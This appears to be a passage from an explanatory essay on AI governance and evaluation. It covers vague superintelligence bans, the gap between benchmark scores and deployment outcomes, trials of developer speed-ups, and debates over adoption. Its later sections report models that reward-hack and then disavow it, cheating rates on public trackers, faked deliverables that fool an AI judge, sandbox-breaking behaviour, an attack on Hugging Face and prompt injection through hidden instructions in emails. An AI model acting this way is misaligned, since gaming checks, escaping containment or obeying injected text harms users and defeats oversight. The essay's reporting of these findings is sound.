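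Lawmakers could make up for a vague definition by raising the penalty. At a penalty of 10, even a 15% chance of conviction would be enough to deter, and both bans carry heavy penalties. But juries may hesitate to convict when the sentence is long and the offence unclear, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Vagueness also leads careful companies to avoid anything the law might forbid. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone may consider that an advantage, though the companies that take the most risks are the least likely to be this cautious.

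A vague term can work when the cases that matter are far from the boundary. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, although countries have never agreed where space begins. This has hardly mattered to the ban, because anything in orbit is clearly in space. An international ban on superintelligence might work the same way if companies stayed far below it, but the leading companies are trying to automate AI research, which both bans treat as a precursor. Negotiators would therefore need to settle the borderline cases fairly soon.

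The vague word "superintelligence" may be more useful for getting governments to start talking. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, says more than 125 British parliamentarians recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. They can agree on this without knowing how a court would treat the research agent. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and ControlAI presents its proposed domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

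A treaty couldn't copy the British definition unchanged. That definition compares an AI with one country's government, army, intelligence services and police, and a system that could defeat Luxembourg's might not be able to defeat those of the United States. The Sanders–Casar definition would be easier to apply across countries, because people's cognitive abilities don't depend on where they live. But if each side defended its own bill, American and British negotiators could still disagree about the offline system, which most people would call superintelligent.

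## How well measured capability predicts results in use

Laws and company thresholds are based mainly on what a system can do, but the people who rely on it care about the *deployment outcome*, which is what happens when somebody uses it, including benefits, errors and harm. Several factors besides the test score affect that outcome, as the bakery's bookkeeping agent illustrates. It scored 98% on typed invoices and 80% on handwritten ones. Suppose the bakery gets 1,000 invoices a month, 300 of them handwritten.

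| Step | How a good score can still lead to a bad result |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Even with typed invoices, the chance of getting 50 in a row right is only 36% |
| Fit with real work | The agent makes 74 mistakes a month, not the 20 that its score on typed invoices suggests |
| Permissions | It can pay suppliers at once, so a mistake costs money before anyone sees it |
| Human procedures | A busy owner catches a quarter of the mistakes, where a careful one would catch three quarters |
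| Adoption | The staff don't trust the agent and go on matching invoices by hand |
| Propensity | When the agent can't find a matching delivery, it invents one |

Good procedures can also make up for a poor score. An agent that makes 100 mistakes a month, 90 of which its owner catches, does less harm than the agent in the table would if nobody checked its work.

### Jobs that somebody paid for

Testing AI on real jobs removes some of the guesswork about how well a test matches the work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most were past jobs that they bought from freelancers. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people compare its work with the professional's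 and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. It earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, judges found that 46% of the work was poor in quality, 36% was incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

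The rate has since risen very quickly, according to figures in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

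Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. An owner who runs the same model with less time and no critic should expect worse results. But the models themselves have clearly improved a great deal, since Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8 in a similar set-up, though with a larger budget.

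Whether a 41.3% success rate is useful depends on the price of the job. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a professional if it fails. The AI is worth trying if:

cost of the attempt + cost of checking it < success rate × professional's price

The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If an attempt by Fable 5.2 cost that much and checking were free, the model would be worth trying on projects priced above $363. Using it would lose money on a project at the median price but save money on one at the mean price of $633. This assumes that it succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

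Checking takes work, and automating it has gone badly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched people's. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. On one architecture job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see that it looked nothing like the picture, but AI is still poor at opening and inspecting such files.

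The results also limit what can be inferred from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. On these projects, the models did no worse on jobs that had taken people longer. In minutes, they could finish digital art or coding that takes people hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A five-hour time horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI can do a five-hour job in another trade.

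Even a perfect score would leave out much of what freelancers do, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, being part of a team, or waiting to see whether something succeeds. A freelancer who doesn't understand a brief can call the client, and much of an experienced freelancer's value is in knowing when to ask.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Software tests usually check whether a program gives the right output. The people who maintain a program also care whether a change is easy to understand and fits the rest of the code. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. If 60% of a model's changes passed the tests, maintainers might accept only about 30% of its changes. METR adds that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025,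 had no chance to revise their work after feedback, whereas a human developer would.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) used the maintainer's decision as the standard from the start. For the harder second version, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Some criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both.

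The best reported score, Fable 5.2's 49.1%, is an average across its changes, not the share of them that maintainers would accept. A change that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and any other change gets a weighted total for everything it does well. An average of 49% could therefore come from two changes that scored 0% and 98%, or from two that scored 49% each.

Raising the standard changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Of the eight models Cognition compared, SWE-2 fell from third on the previous version, with 50.0%, to sixth on the new one, with 23.9%. A company that chose it for its earlier score could have been disappointed by how it handled vague instructions.

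An agent's success rate also depends on the company's own code. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test made from 65 code changes that the data company's engineers had already written and accepted. Agents passed 80% of attempts when a change involved only Java, but 55% when it also involved C++. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. That figure is most useful to a company that can recognise the successful attempt, as Snowflake could because its engineers had already written tests for each change.

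### Whether developers got faster

An AI that writes good code does not necessarily save developers time. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects, and randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the surprising difference between the developers' own estimates and the measured times. Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence.

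People still quote the trial, but the tools it used are nearly two years old. METR began another trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Dubach reports that developers who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did held back some tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 20% overall. If the developer withholds three of those four, the trial will measure a saving of only 7%. METR (2026) therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said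 devs were actually slower*, METR adds that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

### Ability without honesty

An agent may be able to do a job and cheat anyway. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. When METR asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew their behaviour went against the user's intentions.

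In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that measures how often models cheat. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI labs, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

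These cheating rates would be hard to guess from the models' abilities. Grok 4.7 scored 47.6% on the earlier version of FrontierCode, not far behind Opus 5.5's 54.6%, but it cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 4.1% for Opus. Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 but cheats at the same rate.

Low rates of cheating can still matter in daily use. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities "many times a day in ordinary work". If an agent met 50 a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, the probability that it would cheat at least once a day would be 33%. At 4.1%, it would be 88%. It is less clear whether ordinary work offers 50 opportunities a day as tempting as those in the test.

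The rates differ on a second test, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, where Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Opus was far more honest than Grok on both tests, but a company can't assume that either test's rates apply to its own work. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that an instruction such as "do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so the same model may cheat more for one customer than for another.

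Cheating also distorts measurements of ability, because a model that finds the answer key can get a better score than one that tries to solve the problem. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore advises evaluators to think more about loopholes in their tasks as models improve.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily behave worse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic's models worked inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, although Mythos 5.2 is the best of the three at finding security flaws. Part of the drop could be because Mythos 5.2 suspected more often that it was being tested.

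### The same model behind different doors

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's test, but when ordinary Fable users ask for help attacking a system, a filter sends their requests to an older model. The filter also blocks most biology research, including harmless work. Two people could therefore get very different results if Anthropic has approved only one of them for Mythos.

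Someone other than the owner can also exploit a model's permissions. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the AI follows them as if they came from the user. Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If a bakery's agent can read emails and make payments, a supplier's invoice could contain hidden instructions to send money to a thief. An ordinary bookkeeping test wouldn't reveal this weakness, because its invoices contain no such instructions.

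### What the people around it do

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by the AI Futures Project, describe a tool from the records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

False alerts do more harm than you would expect from their rate, because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients have it. The tool catches 20 of them and wrongly flags, say, 10% of the other 940. Doctors then get 114 alerts, of which 94 are false. After five false alarms in a row, a doctor may be slow to answer the next alert, even if it is real.

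The war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026 is a much more serious and still disputed case. Maven, an AI system from the software company Palantir that helps select targets, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

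Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, a human analyst working from it could have made the same mistake, and the military needs newer information. If officers ignored warnings, it needs a procedure that stops a strike until someone has answered those warnings. If people trusted the system too much, it needs more time or more reviewers for each target. A better model might have detected the error or made the old information more convincing.

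The speed of the campaign doesn't settle the matter either. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but ten teams working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target, and a hundred teams would have more than two hours. Planners may also have checked some of the targets long before the war.

It is unclear whether AI proposed the school as a target, and whether people would have attacked it anyway. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by November 26. Outlook India reported in September, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Amodei told reporters in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

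Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. If that is right, a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the school, because the military already followed one. Such a rule helps only if the person has the time, information and authority to say no.

### How fast people take it up

A system's harms and benefits depend on how many people use it and what they use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods.

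The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking their hospital. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The AI Futures Project also points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an untested update. After its owner briefly took it down, millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

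The two sides are partly measuring different things. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study that found this put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points:

productivity gain = share of hours spent with AI × gain per hour

Both ends of the range imply a gain of 25% per hour. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, it would have added at most 3.5% to their total output. AI can therefore spread faster than the personal computer did and still barely show up in economic statistics for a while.

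These figures are old, and the AI Futures Project predicted that use would only rise. It also argues that time spent using AI is a poor measure of importance, since somebody advising a president could get a disastrous tariff policy from a chatbot in ten minutes. The users who matter most in its forecasts are the AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. Slow adoption by hospitals, though it protects patients from a bad tool, does not slow automated AI research.

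### Where the two camps agree

The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk later in 2025, the project and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. This standard is higher than most definitions of AGI and close to some definitions of superintelligence.

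They expect that until strong AGI arrives, people whose tasks AI takes over will usually be able to move to other tasks. They also expect that automating one part of AI research will leave the rest as a bottleneck, and that companies will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. Strong AGI would remove these limits, because it could learn the new tasks as fast as people did. Both sides agree that if it arrived within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, if it matched the best people at many jobs but not yet at all of them.

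They also made predictions for the next few years, some of which we can now check.

| What both sides expected | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI might match experts on all the benchmarks in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports by 2027 or 2028 | Fable 5.2 scored 74% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the hardest |
| AI might still be unreliable at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Fable 5.2 failed about one in nine tasks on part of OSWorld, a test of using ordinary software |
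| AI would speed up AI research, but not dramatically | METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast |
| AI would not be able to work alone for long periods | An AI worked on one programming task for 19 days without human involvement |
| AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 | Fable 5.2 solved an open problem about black holes, largely on its own |

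The first two predictions are holding up, although the second was only that failure wouldn't surprise anyone. Whether a doubling counts as "dramatic" is subjective.

The prediction about working alone already looks too cautious, at least for programming. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the 19-day run came from a benchmark in which AI must rebuild a whole program without seeing its code. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program in 14 hours for $251, a job that would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The length of the 19-day run is weaker evidence, because no model solved any of the largest tasks. However, the benchmark's tasks have an exact standard of success, which most jobs lack.

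The prediction about science has been the least accurate. Physicists showed in 1983 that, in certain model universes, black holes form abruptly as the universe heats up, but the result covered only large universes. A 2003 calculation for very small ones had been too laborious to finish. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 finished it, showing that the change is abrupt there too. This is a discovery even if people chose the problem, just as it would be for a doctoral student whose supervisor chose it. The prediction may hold for longer in fields where discoveries require months of laboratory work.

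So both camps underestimated AI on at least two points within about a year. This suggests that agreement between opponents is weaker evidence than it seems when both are forecasting a fast-moving technology. It doesn't refute their claim that AI remains a normal technology for now, since a system can finish a difficult calculation without changing how most people work.

### Learning from a record that may not apply

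The camps differ most over what to infer from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so policy should respond to what happens when people use AI. The AI Futures Project objects to the argument that work on a danger can wait because the danger is speculative or not yet immediate. If a future system differs enough from earlier ones, we can't infer from their record that it is safe.

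Even for an unchanged system, a clean record proves less than people often assume. If a system has done n independent jobs without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster per job is below about:

3 / n

After a million such jobs, the limit is three in a million. If the company then runs 100 million more, the earlier record is still compatible with about 300 disasters among them. The formula works only if the new jobs resemble the old ones and the system stays the same.

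AI systems change quickly. In Anthropic's comparison, the automation rate rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2, so a manager who had rejected Fable 5.1 on good evidence would have needed to test again. The rate at which Anthropic's models reached outside their enclosure fell almost sevenfold between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Neither change required superintelligence, but in both cases the older model's results would have been a misleading guide to the newer one.

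The other side can answer that judgements made without a record of use are often worse. Epic relied on internal tests to predict how its system would perform in hospitals, and only use in hospitals showed how wrong that prediction was. A policy based on hypothetical systems could also do unnoticed harm, for example by keeping a useful tool from patients.

A system's record can also reveal a cause of behavior that persists in later systems. In June 2025, METR warned that models were exploiting flaws in its tests to get better scores. A year later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve a hacking challenge, which Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) covers. METR's findings were a good guide to the motive for the attack but not to its scale, since cheating on a test had harmed nobody outside it.

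The camps agree more on practical advice than on theory. In the Asterisk essay, they agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, keep today's systems from controlling anything critical on their own, and have independent auditors examine models both during and after training. Auditing during training makes sense only if outcomes alone aren't enough to judge a system. The camps still disagree about whether restrictions will hold once AI far exceeds human ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which would give people a reason to doubt their view before any disaster happens.
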